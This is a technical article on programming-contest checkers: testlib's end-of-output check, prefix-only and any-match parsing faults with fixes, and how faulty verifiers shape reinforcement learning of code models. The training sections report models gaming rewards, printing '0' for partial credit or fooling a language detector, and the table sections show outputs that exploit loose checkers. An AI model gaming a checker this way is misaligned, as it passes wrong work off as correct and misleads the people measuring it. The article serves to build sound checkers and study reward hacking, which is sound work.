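# Unread trailing output and prefix-only parsing in programming-problem checkers

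## How a program's output becomes a verdict and a reward

A checker is a program that decides whether another program's output is correct. Programming contests use checkers to judge contestants' programs, and AI developers use them to score the code that models write during training. Some checkers read only the values they expect at the start of an output and accept it if those values are correct. This is called prefix-only parsing, and the unread remainder is called trailing output. Other checkers ignore so many differences in spacing, letter case or order that they treat a wrong output as equal to the right one.

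### From test input to verdict

A contest problem consists of a written task and a set of test cases, most of which contestants never see. Each test case pairs an input with a reference answer, which is usually the output of a solution the problem setters trust. The contestant's program, called the submission, reads the input and prints output.

Zlobober, a user of the contest site Codeforces, wrote a guide to checkers whose main example is the task of reading two integers between −1000 and 1000 and printing their sum. Suppose one test asks for the sum of 3 and 4.

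Before any submission runs, an input validator checks that the test input obeys the limits in the problem statement, here that it holds two integers in the permitted range. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem. A validator does not check a submission's output, but leaving it out can still lead to wrong verdicts, because a correct program that receives an invalid input may crash or print nonsense and then be marked wrong. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 67.1% of the 1.18 million generated tests in CodeContests, a widely used dataset of contest problems, passed validation.

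The judging system runs the submission on the input, stores what it prints, and hands the checker three files:

- the test input, here "3 4";
- the submission's output;
- the reference answer, here "7".

If a problem asks for a sum, the checker can ignore the input and compare the submission's output with the reference file. If it asks for a route through a road network, the checker also needs the input to confirm that the roads on the route exist. The reference file doesn't have to contain an answer. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for distributing contest problems, allows it to contain instructions to the checker in any format. Names vary between systems, which causes some confusion. Kattis calls the checker an "output validator" and the reference an "answer file", while in *ScaleBox* (2026), a system that runs code checks for model training, the file named answer.txt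 contains the submission's output.

The checker then returns a verdict. Checkers written with testlib, which MikeMirzayanov describes as the standard C++ library among problem-setters, choose from five:

- OK;
- wrong answer;
- presentation error, for output that breaks the required format;
- partially correct;
- fail, which signals a fault in the checker or the reference answer and calls for an investigation by the judges.

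Codeforces counts presentation errors as wrong answers because the two are hard to tell apart. On Kattis, the checker exits with code 42 to accept and 43 to reject. Any other code, including 0, means that the checker malfunctioned, so a crash cannot be mistaken for a verdict. ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the rules of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, also list three verdicts that need no checker, "Time Limit Exceeded", "Runtime Error" and "Compiler Error". In an ordinary pass-fail problem, a submission is accepted only if it passes every test case.

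In interactive problems, the submission exchanges messages with an interactor instead of handing over a finished output. The interactor is a program that reads each message while the submission runs and sends back the next piece of input.

### Why identical text is too strict

The simplest checker compares the output with the reference character by character. According to Wang and colleagues, most earlier work on code models did this. Such a checker can reject correct output when a problem has more than one right answer, as about a quarter of Codeforces problems do by Wang and colleagues' count. For example, a problem may ask for a list of jobs in which every job comes after the jobs it depends on. Ten jobs with no dependencies have more than 3.6 million valid orders, and the reference file holds one of them. Each problem of this kind needs its own checker, known as a special judge, which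 tests whether the output has the required property.

Comparing output as text can reject a correct decimal number, even when the problem has only one answer. If the reference is 0.0314 and a submission prints 3.14000000e-2, the text differs although the values are equal. Rounding can also change the last digits of a correct calculation. Checkers therefore accept a number within a stated tolerance, either absolute or relative to the size of the reference.

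Few problem-setters want to fail a program for an extra space at the end of a line. Kattis' default checker splits the program's output and the reference answer into tokens, which are runs of characters without whitespace, and compares the tokens one by one. It therefore treats any stretch of spaces and line breaks the same as any other.

An output identical to a correct reference is itself correct, so exact comparison can err only by rejecting correct outputs. *ScaleBox* therefore tries exact comparison first and runs the slower special judge only on outputs that fail it. Any looser comparison accepts some text that differs from the reference, so the checker's author has to decide which differences matter.

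### Five outputs for the sum of 3 and 4

Under the ICPC rules, unless the problem says otherwise, an output is wrong if it contains extra text, such as debugging messages, or uses the wrong letter case. Whitespace before or after the answer does not affect the verdict. The examples below apply these rules to five possible outputs for the sum of 3 and 4.

| Output | Tokens | Permitted | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
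| "7" | 1 | yes | the answer and nothing else |
| "7 8" | 2 | no | a surplus value follows the right one |
| "8 7" | 2 | no | the right value comes after a wrong one |
| "7abc" | 1 | no | the token begins with the right digit but is not a number |
| "7" followed by blank lines | 1 | yes | only whitespace stands between the answer and the end of the file |

The end of the file (EOF) is the point after the last character. To enforce these rules, a checker must find the 7 and then confirm that only whitespace lies between it and EOF.

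When the correct answer is 7, comparing a checker's verdicts on "7 8" and "8 7" helps to tell faults apart. A checker that reads one value and stops will accept "7 8" and reject "8 7". A checker that treats the output as a list of candidates and looks for any match will accept both. Blank lines are a difference of format, and a checker that rejects them is too strict under the ICPC rules. Some problems set stricter rules, for instance when the task is to draw a pattern out of spaces, and blank lines may then count as an error.

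### Measuring a checker's mistakes

A judge makes a false acceptance when it passes a wrong output or program, and a false rejection when it fails a correct one. *CodeHacker* (2026), a system that searches for test cases to expose faulty contest solutions, also uses a language model to look for both faults in checkers. It calls these faults "too permissive" and "too strict".

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct submissions it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of incorrect submissions it rejects. If a judge accepts 97 of 100 correct programs and 20 of 100 incorrect ones, its TPR is 0.97 and its TNR is 0.80. Both rates are needed to assess a judge, since one that rejects every submission has a perfect TNR.

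For many problems in CodeContests, the tests reject nearly every program, whether correct or not. Wang and colleagues ran up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect human submissions for each of 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 problems, the dataset's TPR was at most 0.1 and its TNR was at least 0.9, so nearly every correct program failed. They traced this to invalid test inputs and to the lack of special judges for problems with several correct answers.

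These rates reflect both the tests and the checker. A wrong program can pass because no test triggers its bug, even if the checker judged each output correctly, and Wang and colleagues read a low TNR mainly as a sign of poor test coverage. The rates also depend on the sample of programs. Contestants seldom print extra answers on purpose, so a checker that ignores trailing output could still score a high TNR on their submissions.

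### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several programs for the same problem. Each attempt is called a rollout and receives a number as its reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that attempts with higher rewards become more likely.

The reward is usually all-or-nothing. A program earns 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise, or +1 and −1 in the training runs of Wang and colleagues. This works poorly on hard problems, which often yield no successful attempt, because a group of rollouts that all score 0 gives the algorithm nothing to compare. The alternative is to reward the fraction of tests passed, so a program that passes 15 of 20 tests earns 0.75. Contests have the same two options, and Kattis distinguishes pass-fail problems from scoring problems, in which points for separate tests add up. *RefineRL*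 (2026) describes a variant that counts only the tests passed before the first failure.

Rewarding programs for the fraction of tests they pass has helped less than one might expect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, trained the same models with fractional and all-or-nothing rewards, holding everything else fixed. In their main comparison, a single attempt solved 40.6% of test problems after all-or-nothing training and 40.9% after fractional training. With sixteen attempts per problem, the all-or-nothing model solved 57.6% and the fractional model 55.6%. They attribute this to the fraction of tests passed being a poor measure of how close a program is to correct, since a crude shortcut may pass many tests and a nearly correct program may pass few.

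Partial credit can also train models to write programs that run but don't solve the problem. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a program earned 0.2 if it finished without an error but printed a wrong answer. The models learned to collect the 0.2, in some cases by writing programs that printed "0" regardless of the problem.

Requiring a pass on every test protects against a single weak test but not against a faulty checker. Suppose a problem has 20 tests and a wrong program passes only one of them, because that test is weak. All-or-nothing reward gives the program 0, while fractional reward gives it 0.05. But the same checker judges all 20 outputs, so if it overlooks trailing output on one test, it will overlook it on the rest.

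### Why false acceptance costs more in training

When a checker wrongly accepts a contestant's program, the contestant gains credit for only one problem, because under ICPC rules a team can score a given problem only once. During training, the same checker scores a policy's programs thousands of times, and each reward changes what the policy writes next.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the average of its group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight rollouts in a group are wrong, a sound checker scores them all 0 and the policy doesn't change. If the checker wrongly accepts one of them, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33. The accepted program then gets a weight of about +2.65, the same as a single correct program would have received, and the others get about −0.38 each.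 In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in reward programs, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude more generally that GRPO "amplifies whatever the verifier accepts", where a verifier is any program that assigns such rewards.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers and planted specific errors in an otherwise perfect verifier. When the verifier accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", training levelled off below the score that a clean verifier produced. When the word was "python", the models began writing Python-like code with made-up results, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. False rejections did much less harm, because they push a model to try other responses, while false acceptances reward it for repeating the same ones. Even a verifier that rejected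 every answer written in English only delayed learning, since one model switched to Chinese and the other found a way to fool the language detector.

The rate of false acceptance before training poorly predicted the outcome. Egashira and colleagues compared a verifier that accepted answers slightly above or below the true sum with one that accepted near misses on only one side. The one-sided verifier accepted fewer wrong answers before training but led to worse results.

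Random errors are much less harmful. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), models trained on code reached a peak average test score of 0.892 when the verifier's false acceptance and false rejection rates were each 5%, and 0.869 when they were each 30%. The paper also finds no general reason to worry more about false acceptances than false rejections when both are random. The evidence on this is mixed. In another code experiment, which Gupta and Joshi review, the two error rates added up to 0.7 in both noisy cases. The model scored 14.6 when false acceptances dominated and 16.0 when false rejections did, compared with 20.8 with a clean reward.

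A checker's mistakes are systematic. Zhang (2026) points out in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* that a test suite that accepts a wrong program accepts it every time. Even so, Zhang's experiment found little damage. Models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters trained for 400 steps on short Python tasks, some with the tasks' original three or so tests and others with about a hundred extra ones. In the main model family, the weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, yet the two groups finished 0.20 points apart on unseen tasks, and wrongly rewarded programs did not become more common during training. However, the models were small and the runs short. The gaps in the tests also differed from task to task, so no single habit was likely to be rewarded on all of them, whereas a checker that stops reading early leaves the same gap in every problem it judges.

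## How testlib detects output that was never read

Zlobober's checker for the sum problem reads one integer from the submission's output and one from the reference answer, and accepts the output if they are equal. Its code doesn't check for the end of the output, but testlib checks for trailing output itself when a checker reports its verdict. Adding a call to readEof, the testlib function that requires the end of a file, is therefore unnecessary. It would also make the checker reject any output that ends with a line break.

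### The check inside quit

A testlib checker finishes by calling `quitf` with a verdict and a comment, such as "The sum is correct." `quitf` passes both to `quit`, which reports the verdict and ends the program. In *testlib.h*, the C++ file that holds the whole library, Mirzayanov put the end-of-output check inside `quit`, so people writing checkers don't have to remember to add it.

In testlib 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT, a development version with a copyright notice running to 2022, the quit function checks for unread output when the verdict is ok, partially correct or a number of points. It starts at the first character the checker hasn't read and skips any whitespace. The verdict stands if quit then reaches the end of the file. Otherwise, quit replaces the verdict and comment with a presentation error that reads "Extra information in the output file". It skips this check for the other verdicts because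 they already give the submission no credit.

Testlib counts only four characters as whitespace: space, tab, line feed and carriage return. A non-breaking space or a null character after the answer counts as extra information, even though it may not be visible on a screen.

The older version 0.8.5 of *testlib.h*, whose copyright notice runs to 2013, checks for unread output only when the verdict is ok. Suppose a checker awards 50 points for a fairly short route through a road network, and a submission prints such a route followed by a second one. The submission keeps its 50 points under version 0.8.5 but gets a presentation error under 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT. Anyone who reuses an old scoring checker therefore needs to know which version of testlib came with it.

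The newest version of testlib listed in MikeMirzayanov's *Releases* is 0.9.41. Its release notes record four changes, none of which concerns the end of the output. MikeMirzayanov says that problems for Codeforces rounds must use testlib, and that its code is now so long and old that any edit risks accidentally changing its behaviour.

### The sum checker on "7 8"

Suppose the test asks for the sum of 3 and 4 and the submission prints "7 8". Zlobober's checker then runs as follows.

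1. It opens the test input, the submission's output and the reference answer as three streams, named inf, ouf and ans. A stream is a file together with a position that marks how far the program has read.
2. It calls readInt on ouf with the limits −2000 and 2000. The function collects characters until it meets whitespace, which gives the token "7", and puts the space back. It converts the token to the number 7 and confirms that 7 lies within the limits. The reading position is now at the space between 7 and 8.
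3. It calls readInt on ans and gets 7.
4. The numbers are equal, so it calls quitf with the verdict ok.
5. Quit makes the end-of-output check. It moves past the space and finds the character 8.
6. Quit calls itself again with an internal verdict named dirt, which does not trigger a second check. It prints the message about extra information and changes the verdict to presentation error.
7. The checker exits with code 2, the default for a presentation error, instead of 0, the default for ok.

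The same checker handles the other outputs from the previous section correctly too.

| Output | What readInt does | Verdict | Does quit check for trailing output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | returns 7 | ok | yes, and finds none |
| "7 8" | returns 7 | presentation error | yes, and finds the 8 |
| "8 7" | returns 8 | wrong answer | no |
| "7abc" | stops the checker | presentation error | no |
| "7" followed by blank lines | returns 7 | ok | yes, and finds only whitespace |
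| nothing at all | stops the checker | presentation error | no |

The output "7abc" fails because readInt only converts whole tokens. Many conversion functions in general-purpose languages would return 7 and ignore the letters. For integers, testlib also rejects "07", "+7" and "7.0". An output of 5000 converts but is outside the allowed range. The comment in Zlobober's code lists the verdict for this as a presentation error, but testlib version 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT returns a wrong answer.

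The check is more useful when the length of the answer varies. In Zlobober's second example, the task is to find the heaviest simple path between two points of a network. A submission prints the number of points on its path and then the points, and the checker reads that many points. If a submission prints a count of three followed by four points, the checker evaluates a path of three and never reads the fourth. The `quit` function detects the extra point without any code specific to paths.

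### Comparing two sequences to the end

Quit checks for unread text in the submission's output but not in the reference answer. Suppose a problem asks for the sum and product of 3 and 4, so the reference answer is "7 12", but the checker's author forgets the product. The checker reads 7 from each file and calls quitf with ok. It accepts a submission that prints only "7" and rejects a correct one that prints "7 12" for extra information. The author would probably notice soon, because the model solution would fail too.

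A checker for sequences of unknown length cannot rely on quit alone, because it has to find the end of both files. Wcmp, a ready-made checker that comes with testlib, compares two files token by token. Before each step it tests whether either file has run out. If neither has, it reads one token from each, and at the first difference it reports a wrong answer with the position of the token. Once one of the files has run out, there are three possibilities:

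- both files are at their end, and the verdict is ok;
- only the reference answer is at its end, and the verdict is a wrong answer with a message about extra tokens;
- only the submission's output is at its end, and the verdict is a wrong answer with a message about an unexpected end of file.

With the reference "7" and the output "7 8", wcmp matches the first pair of tokens, reaches the end of the reference and reports that the output has extra tokens. Its verdict is wrong answer, whereas the sum checker's was presentation error.

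Of the two checks after the loop, the one for missing tokens is more important. If wcmp omitted the check for extra tokens and called quitf with ok, quit would still catch the extra tokens, and only the name of the verdict would differ. Without the check for missing tokens, wcmp would accept any output that broke off early. An empty output would pass every test, since the loop would end before its first comparison and quit would find nothing unread.

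Wcmp did not always behave this way. According to the list of changes at the top of *testlib.h*, wcmp and ncmp, a similar checker for sequences of integers, "now" return a wrong-answer verdict if the reference answer is a "suffix or prefix of the output". The prefix case is the one above, where the answer is "7" and the output is "7 8". The suffix case is harder to interpret, because if the answer is "7" and the output is "8 7", the first tokens already differ and a special rule seems pointless. The entry may refer to the opposite case, where the output is the beginning of a longer answer. It doesn't include the verdict the checkers returned before the change.

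The change was made between 2005, when MikeMirzayanov published the first version of testlib, and about 2013, since its entry already appears in version 0.8.5. It was probably made early in that period, because the list of changes runs from newest to oldest and only eight of the 36 entries in version 0.8.5 are below this one. Support for interactors and strict reading both came later.

### Three ways to test for the end of a file

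Testlib has three functions for this purpose, and their names are easy to mix up.

| Function | Skips whitespace first | At the end of the file | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| eof | no | returns true | returns false |
| seekEof | yes | returns true | returns false |
| readEof | no | lets the program continue | stops the program with "Expected EOF" |

Most programs print a line break after their last value, and this line break is still unread after the checker reads the 7. At this point, eof returns false, seekEof returns true, and readEof stops the checker with a presentation error. Adding readEof to the sum checker would therefore make it reject nearly every correct submission. Quit uses seekEof, and checker authors who want an explicit test elsewhere should use it too. In the comments of *testlib.h*, Mirzayanov recommends readEof for validators only.

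### Why input validators must call readEof

Testlib reads a test file in strict mode when an input validator checks it, because problem-setters control the file and can make it follow an exact format. Contestants, by contrast, may space their output freely.

In the ordinary, non-strict mode, readInt skips whitespace before a number. In strict mode the number has to begin at the current position, and a stray space is an error. The validator must ask for each separator by name. For the sum problem it could contain these lines:

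```
inf.readInt(-1000, 1000, "a");
inf.readSpace();
inf.readInt(-1000, 1000, "b");
inf.readEoln();
inf.readEof();
```

The fourth line requires a line break. In strict mode, this means a line feed on Linux and a carriage return followed by a line feed on Windows. The fifth line requires that nothing follow, not even a blank line.

A validator cannot rely on quit for this check, because a validator that finds no fault runs to its last line without calling it. Without readEof, the validator above would accept a test file with "3 4" on one line and "5" on the next. A contestant's program that reads two integers would print 7 and pass. A program that adds up every number in the file, which is correct on valid input, would print 12 and fail.

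To stop authors from forgetting the call, testlib keeps a finalize guard, an object that counts calls to quit and successful calls to readEof on the test input. If a validator has made neither call when the program ends, the guard reports a failure with the message "Validator must end with readEof call." The message appears on valid inputs too, so the author sees it the first time the validator runs to its end. The guard also reports a failure if a checker ends without calling quit or quitf, so a checker cannot skip the end-of-output check by returning early.

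A reader of Zlobober's guide asked why a validator had stopped with "FAIL Expected EOF (stdin, line 1)". The message means that the validator called readEof while something on the first line was still unread. A likely cause is a missing call to readEoln, which would leave the line break unread. The verdict is FAIL and not a presentation error because contestants are not responsible for the test input or the reference answer, so testlib turns every verdict on those files into a failure.

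### Text that a checker reads but does not judge

The `quit` function compares the reading position with the end of the file. It does not track what the checker did with earlier characters, so it does not detect text that the checker read and ignored.

The simplest way to cause this is to read a whole line and convert only its beginning:

```
string line = ouf.readLine();
int pans = stoi(line);
```

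If the output is "7 8", readLine returns the entire line and moves the position past it. The C++ function stoi then converts the 7 and ignores the rest. When the checker calls quitf with ok, seekEof finds the end of the file and the wrong output passes. Reading a token and converting it with stoi is safer, because the 8 would stay unread, but "7abc" would still pass.

A checker can also miss extra output when one test file contains several cases. Suppose the output should contain one sum per line, and the checker reads each sum with readInt and then calls nextLine, which discards the rest of the line. If the sums were 7 and 5, the checker would accept a submission that printed "7 8" on the first line and "5 6" on the second. Without the call to nextLine, the checker would read the 8 as the second sum and reject the output. Since readInt already skips line breaks, the call is unnecessary,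 even though it looks careful.

A checker can also miss extra output by reading all of it. If its author doesn't know how many numbers to expect, the checker may collect every number in the output in a list and then compare only the first few with the reference. The read position is then at the end of the file, so `quit` finds no unread output. The checker needs to compare the length of the list as well.

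Testlib lets a checker turn text into a new stream, so it can read a line once and then take numbers from it with readInt. This catches "7abc" but not "7 8", because quit examines only the main output stream. A checker that reads one number from such a line must therefore call seekEof on the new stream before it accepts.

The library's code also has a gap, though it should rarely matter. Version 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT marks the end of a file internally with the number 255, which is also a possible byte value. On most desktop computers, C++ reads that byte as −1, so testlib doesn't confuse it with the end of the file. On Linux machines with ARM processors, compilers normally read it as 255. Judging from the code, an output there of "7", a space, this byte and any further text would look complete after the space, and the sum checker would accept it. UTF-8 text never contains this byte, so a submission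 would have to print it deliberately or through a bug.

### Interactors

In both testlib 0.8.5 and 0.9.40-SNAPSHOT, `quit` skips the end-of-output check when an interactor calls it. The source code contains no explanation, but the reason may be that an interactor reads output while the submission is still running, which the Codeforces guide *Interactors with testlib.h* calls reading "online". To learn whether more output was coming, the interactor would have to wait until the submission printed something or closed its output. If the submission were itself waiting for a reply, both programs would wait until the time limit.

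The exemption can let extra output go undetected. Suppose a submission has to find a hidden number between 1 and 100, and the interactor answers each guess with "higher" or "lower" until the submission declares its final answer. If the hidden number is 42, a submission that declares 42 and immediately afterwards 43 passes, because the interactor accepts after the first declaration and reads no more. If the rules allow only one declaration, the interactor can call seekEof itself before accepting. This is safe only if the problem statement tells contestants to end their programs after the final answer, and even then a submission that keeps running will use up the time limit.

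An interactor can also write a file for an ordinary checker to judge afterwards. The checker treats that file as the submission's output, and quit makes its usual check on it. But the file contains only what the interactor wrote, so if the interactor copied only the first declaration, the checker cannot detect the 43.

### Checkers that bypass the library

Some testlib checkers open the output file with C++'s own file functions, for example because the author already has code for reading a complicated format. Testlib's stream then stays at the beginning of the file. When the checker calls quitf with ok, quit finds the whole output unread and rejects it, even if it is correct.

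This fault errs on the safe side, and an author will see it on the first correct submission, but fixing it the wrong way is dangerous. In ordinary reading, seekEof returns true for a stream that the checker has closed, so closing ouf before the verdict suppresses the error message. Reading ouf to its end and discarding the text does the same. Either way, only the author's own code then protects against trailing output. Ending the program without calling quitf triggers the finalize guard, unless the author has turned it off with disableFinalizeGuard.

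Checkers written without testlib have none of these safeguards. *Writing checkers*, from the documentation of the online judge HHSOJ, strongly recommends testlib but also allows checkers that read the three files themselves. Such a checker returns 0 to accept an output, 7 to award a score, and any other number to reject the output. If it reads only the first integer of the output, finds it equal to the reference and returns 0, the judge accepts "7 8" when the reference is 7.

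Under this convention, a checker can also accept an output by accident. A C++ program returns 0 automatically when it reaches the end of `main`, so if the author forgets to return a verdict for some unusual kind of output, the judge accepts every output of that kind. In a testlib checker, the finalize guard would report the same omission as a failure.

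## How a parser comes to accept a correct beginning

A checker written without testlib has to find the end of the output itself. Authors can easily forget this step because a checker without it still accepts every correct output. Each of the six patterns below accepts some output that begins correctly and then goes wrong.

In the Python examples, `out` is the text the submission printed and `ref` is the reference answer without surrounding whitespace. Each example is the body of a function that returns True to accept. The task is again to add 3 and 4, so `ref` is "7".

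### Reading a fixed number of values

```python
tokens = out.split()
return tokens[0] == ref
```

This accepts "7 8". The `split` function cuts the output into tokens, but the second line looks only at the first one. The fix is to count the tokens too:

```python
return len(tokens) == 1 and tokens[0] == ref
```

The count also takes care of an empty output, which has no first token and would crash the original code.

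When the answer is a list, the submission often prints the length first, and the checker reads that many items. Zlobober warns about loops that count from 0 up to a printed length without first checking that length. If the submission prints −5, the loop never runs, and the checker treats the list as empty. Suppose a problem asks for one or more towns that have a hospital, and the checker rejects the output if any listed town has none. It will accept "-5", because there are no towns to check. Without an end-of-output check, it will also accept "-5" followed by any text.

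Zlobober's fix is to set limits on the length when reading it. Here the lower limit should be 1, since the problem requires at least one town. The checker must still test for extra towns after the list.

### Pairing tokens with zip

```python
for expected, printed in zip(ref.split(), out.split()):
    if expected != printed:
        return False
return True
```

Python's `zip` pairs the first items of two lists, then the second items, and stops when the shorter list runs out. If the expected output is "7" and the program prints "7 8", `zip` pairs the two 7s and never reaches the 8.

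Missing output is a bigger problem here, as it would be in wcmp without its check for missing tokens. A program that prints nothing passes every test, and so does one that correctly prints the first of a thousand answers and then stops.

The smallest fix is to replace `zip` with `zip_longest` from Python's `itertools` module. `zip_longest` continues to the end of the longer list and fills the gaps with `None`, which never equals a token. If the loop compares decimals within a tolerance, `None` will cause an error, so comparing the two lengths first is simpler. Since Python 3.10, `zip` has also had a `strict=True` option, which raises an exception when the lengths differ. The code that calls the checker must then treat this exception as a rejection.

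If all tokens have to match exactly, the checker doesn't need a loop:

```python
return out.split() == ref.split()
```

### Checking only the first line

```python
return out.splitlines()[0].strip() == ref
```

This rejects "7 8" but accepts a 7 with an 8 on the next line, so an author who tries only "7 8" will miss the fault. The rule is also too strict in one respect. It rejects a correct answer that comes after a blank line, although the ICPC rules allow leading whitespace. Comparing the whole text fixes both problems:

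```python
return out.strip() == ref
```

### Comparing with startswith

```python
return out.startswith(ref)
```

An author might use `startswith` to allow for the line break after the answer. But `startswith` compares characters and ignores where a token ends, so if the correct answer is 7, it accepts "7abc" and "70" as well as "7 8". If the correct answer is 1, it accepts every positive whole number whose first digit is 1. In C, `strncmp` has the same effect if it compares only as many characters as the reference answer contains.

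Swapping the two texts, as in `ref.startswith(out.strip())`, creates the opposite fault. If the reference is "12", this version accepts "1" and an empty output. Testing whether `out.strip()` and `ref` are equal fixes both faults.

### Reading a number from the front of a token

The next example is in C++ and follows Kattis conventions, where the checker receives the submission's output on standard input and exits with code 42 to accept or 43 to reject. The stream `answer` reads from the reference file.

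```cpp
int printed = 0, expected = 0;
cin >> printed;
answer >> expected;
return printed == expected ? 42 : 43;
```

When C++'s `>>` operator reads an integer, it skips whitespace, collects characters as long as they can form an integer, and stops at the first one that doesn't fit. Given "7abc" or "7.9", it reads 7 and leaves the rest unread. C's `atoi` and JavaScript's `parseInt` also return 7 for both strings, while Python's `int` raises an error.

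To fix the checker, replace its second line with an attempt to read one more token:

```cpp
string rest;
if (!(cin >> printed) || (cin >> rest)) return 43;
```

Trying to read `rest` catches both the "abc" in "7abc" and the 8 in "7 8". The line must also check that the first read succeeded. If the output is "abc", C++ stores 0 in `printed`, so the original checker would accept it whenever the correct sum is 0. Trying to read `rest` would not catch this error, because once a read has failed, later reads from the same stream fail too.

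Testing `cin.eof()` instead would make the checker reject most correct submissions because, like testlib's `eof`, it is false while a line break after the 7 is still unread.

### Looping until the reference ends

```python
printed = out.split()
for i, expected in enumerate(ref.split()):
    if i >= len(printed) or printed[i] != expected:
        return False
return True
```

Unlike the version with `zip`, this loop rejects an output that ends too early. But it stops after the last reference token, so "7 8" passes.

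If the reference is empty, the loop never runs and the checker accepts any output. The `zip` and `startswith` checkers have the same weakness. Kattis allows empty answer files, and sometimes an empty answer is correct, for example when a problem asks for all towns without a hospital and every town has one. The file may also be empty by accident, perhaps because the reference solution crashed before printing.

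The fix is to change the last line:

```python
return len(printed) == len(ref.split())
```

If the reference is empty, only an empty output now passes. When a reference is accidentally empty, correct programs will fail, and the problem-setter is much more likely to notice that than a test that everyone passes.

### Rules that search for the answer

The six patterns above are all first-match rules, meaning that they take the answer from the beginning of the output. Other checkers search more widely, for instance so that they can accept "The sum is 7". They may use an any-match rule, which accepts if the answer appears in any of several places, or a last-match rule, which takes the answer from the end. Common versions are:

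- `ref in out`, an any-match rule that finds the answer anywhere in the text, even inside a number such as 17;
- `ref in out.split()`, an any-match rule that needs a whole token to match;
- `any(line.strip() == ref for line in out.splitlines())`, an any-match rule that needs a whole line to match;
- `out.split()[-1] == ref`, a last-match rule that looks only at the final token.

The table shows which rules accept the five outputs from the sum task. The last two columns show additional outputs that put the 7 and the 8 on separate lines.

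| Rule | "7" | "7 8" | "8 7" | "7abc" | "7" and blank lines | 7, then 8 on a new line | 8, then 7 on a new line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens equal (sound) | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| First value only | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Pairing with `zip` | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| First line only | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| `startswith` | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
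| C++ number reading | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Loop to end of reference | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Anywhere in the text | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Any token | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Any line | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Last token | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The original five outputs don't expose every fault. The first-line and any-line rules give the same verdicts on them as the sound checker, because the surplus value is always on the same line as the answer. The first-value, `zip` and loop-to-end rules also give the same verdicts as one another. An empty output distinguishes them, since the first-value rule crashes, the `zip` rule accepts it and the loop-to-end rule rejects it.

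Any-token rules are more dangerous than first-value rules because they let a program guess repeatedly. Since the sum always lies between −2000 and 2000, a program that ignores its input and prints all 4,001 possible values in ascending order passes every test under the any-token rule. The same program passes under the first-value rule only when the sum is −2000, and under the last-token rule only when the sum is 2000.

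Adding an end-of-output check to an any-match or last-match rule does not help, because the checker has already read the whole output. For the sum task, the checker must require the output to contain exactly one token.

### Files with many test cases

Under the ICPC rules, each input holds a single test case unless the problem states otherwise, and the judging system restarts the program for each one. When a problem puts many cases in one file instead, it matters where the extra output appears.

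Suppose a file contains three sums with the answers 7, 5 and 9, and the checker reads three tokens and stops. If a program prints "7 8" for the first case, the checker takes the 8 as the answer to the second case and rejects the output. Its error message will probably point to the second case, even if the program answered it correctly. If the program instead prints "9 8" for the last case, the checker accepts the output because it never reads the 8. A program can print an extra token like this by accident if its loop runs once too often and answers a fourth case that doesn't exist.

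Sometimes the surplus happens to match the next answer. On the file above, a program that prints every answer twice outputs "7 7 5 5 9 9" and fails at the second token. If all three sums were 7, the checker would read three 7s and accept. Such a program can pass only if all the answers in the file are equal, because every token after the first is a copy of an earlier answer. This is most likely on yes-or-no problems, where every case in a small file may have the answer "yes".

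If each case has its own file, the same program passes every test, because the checker always stops after the first copy. Putting many cases in one file therefore gives some protection against a prefix-only checker.

A checker loses this protection if it reads the output line by line and looks only at the first token of each line. It misses surplus output in every case, like the testlib checker that calls nextLine after each sum. It should instead compare all the tokens on each line and check that the output has the right number of lines.

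### Contest systems outside testlib

Kattis describes its default output validator as "essentially a beefed-up diff", referring to the standard program that lists the differences between two files. The specification has no separate rule for tokens left in the output after the answer file ends. They most likely count as a difference, since diff would report them and the ICPC rules forbid extra output. But Kattis also describes the comparison as "token by token", which would fit a loop that stops at the end of the answer file.

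DOMjudge, a system for running programming contests, includes the default validator from Kattis' problemtools package, so its default comparison should treat trailing output the same way. Under the DOMjudge team manual, contestants' output "must comply exactly with the specifications of the judges", which rules out a surplus 8.

Blank lines after the answer are normally harmless in this validator, but problem-setters can turn on the `space_change_sensitive` option, which rejects changes in the amount of whitespace. It is less clear which characters count as whitespace. Matistjati's *2025-09 progress*, a to-do list for updating problemtools to a newer version of the format, includes a check that the validator handles line feeds, carriage returns and two kinds of tab as the specification requires. If the validator did not count one of these as whitespace, it could mistake an invisible character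 after the 7 for trailing output.

A problem with several valid outputs usually needs a custom validator, which replaces the default one. Exit code 42 then means acceptance, whether or not the validator has read the whole output. C++ helper functions for writing such validators include `accept`, which exits with 42 without checking for unread output, a check that testlib makes automatically. They also present the output as an ordinary C++ stream, so a validator that reads integers with `>>` will read "7abc" as 7.

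The legacy version of Kattis' problem format allowed several output validators per problem and required all of them to accept. An author could therefore add a second program just to check the output's format. According to Kattis' *Changelog*, version 2025-09 allows only one validator, so that program must also do the end-of-output check.

The same version adds support for test data that validators must reject. For the sum task, an author could supply the answer "7" and the invalid output "7 8", and the validator would have to accept the first and reject the second. In the 2023 draft, Kattis makes these invalid outputs optional but requires the validator to accept the problem's sample answers. Those answers contain no extra output, so a prefix-only validator accepts them without revealing its fault.

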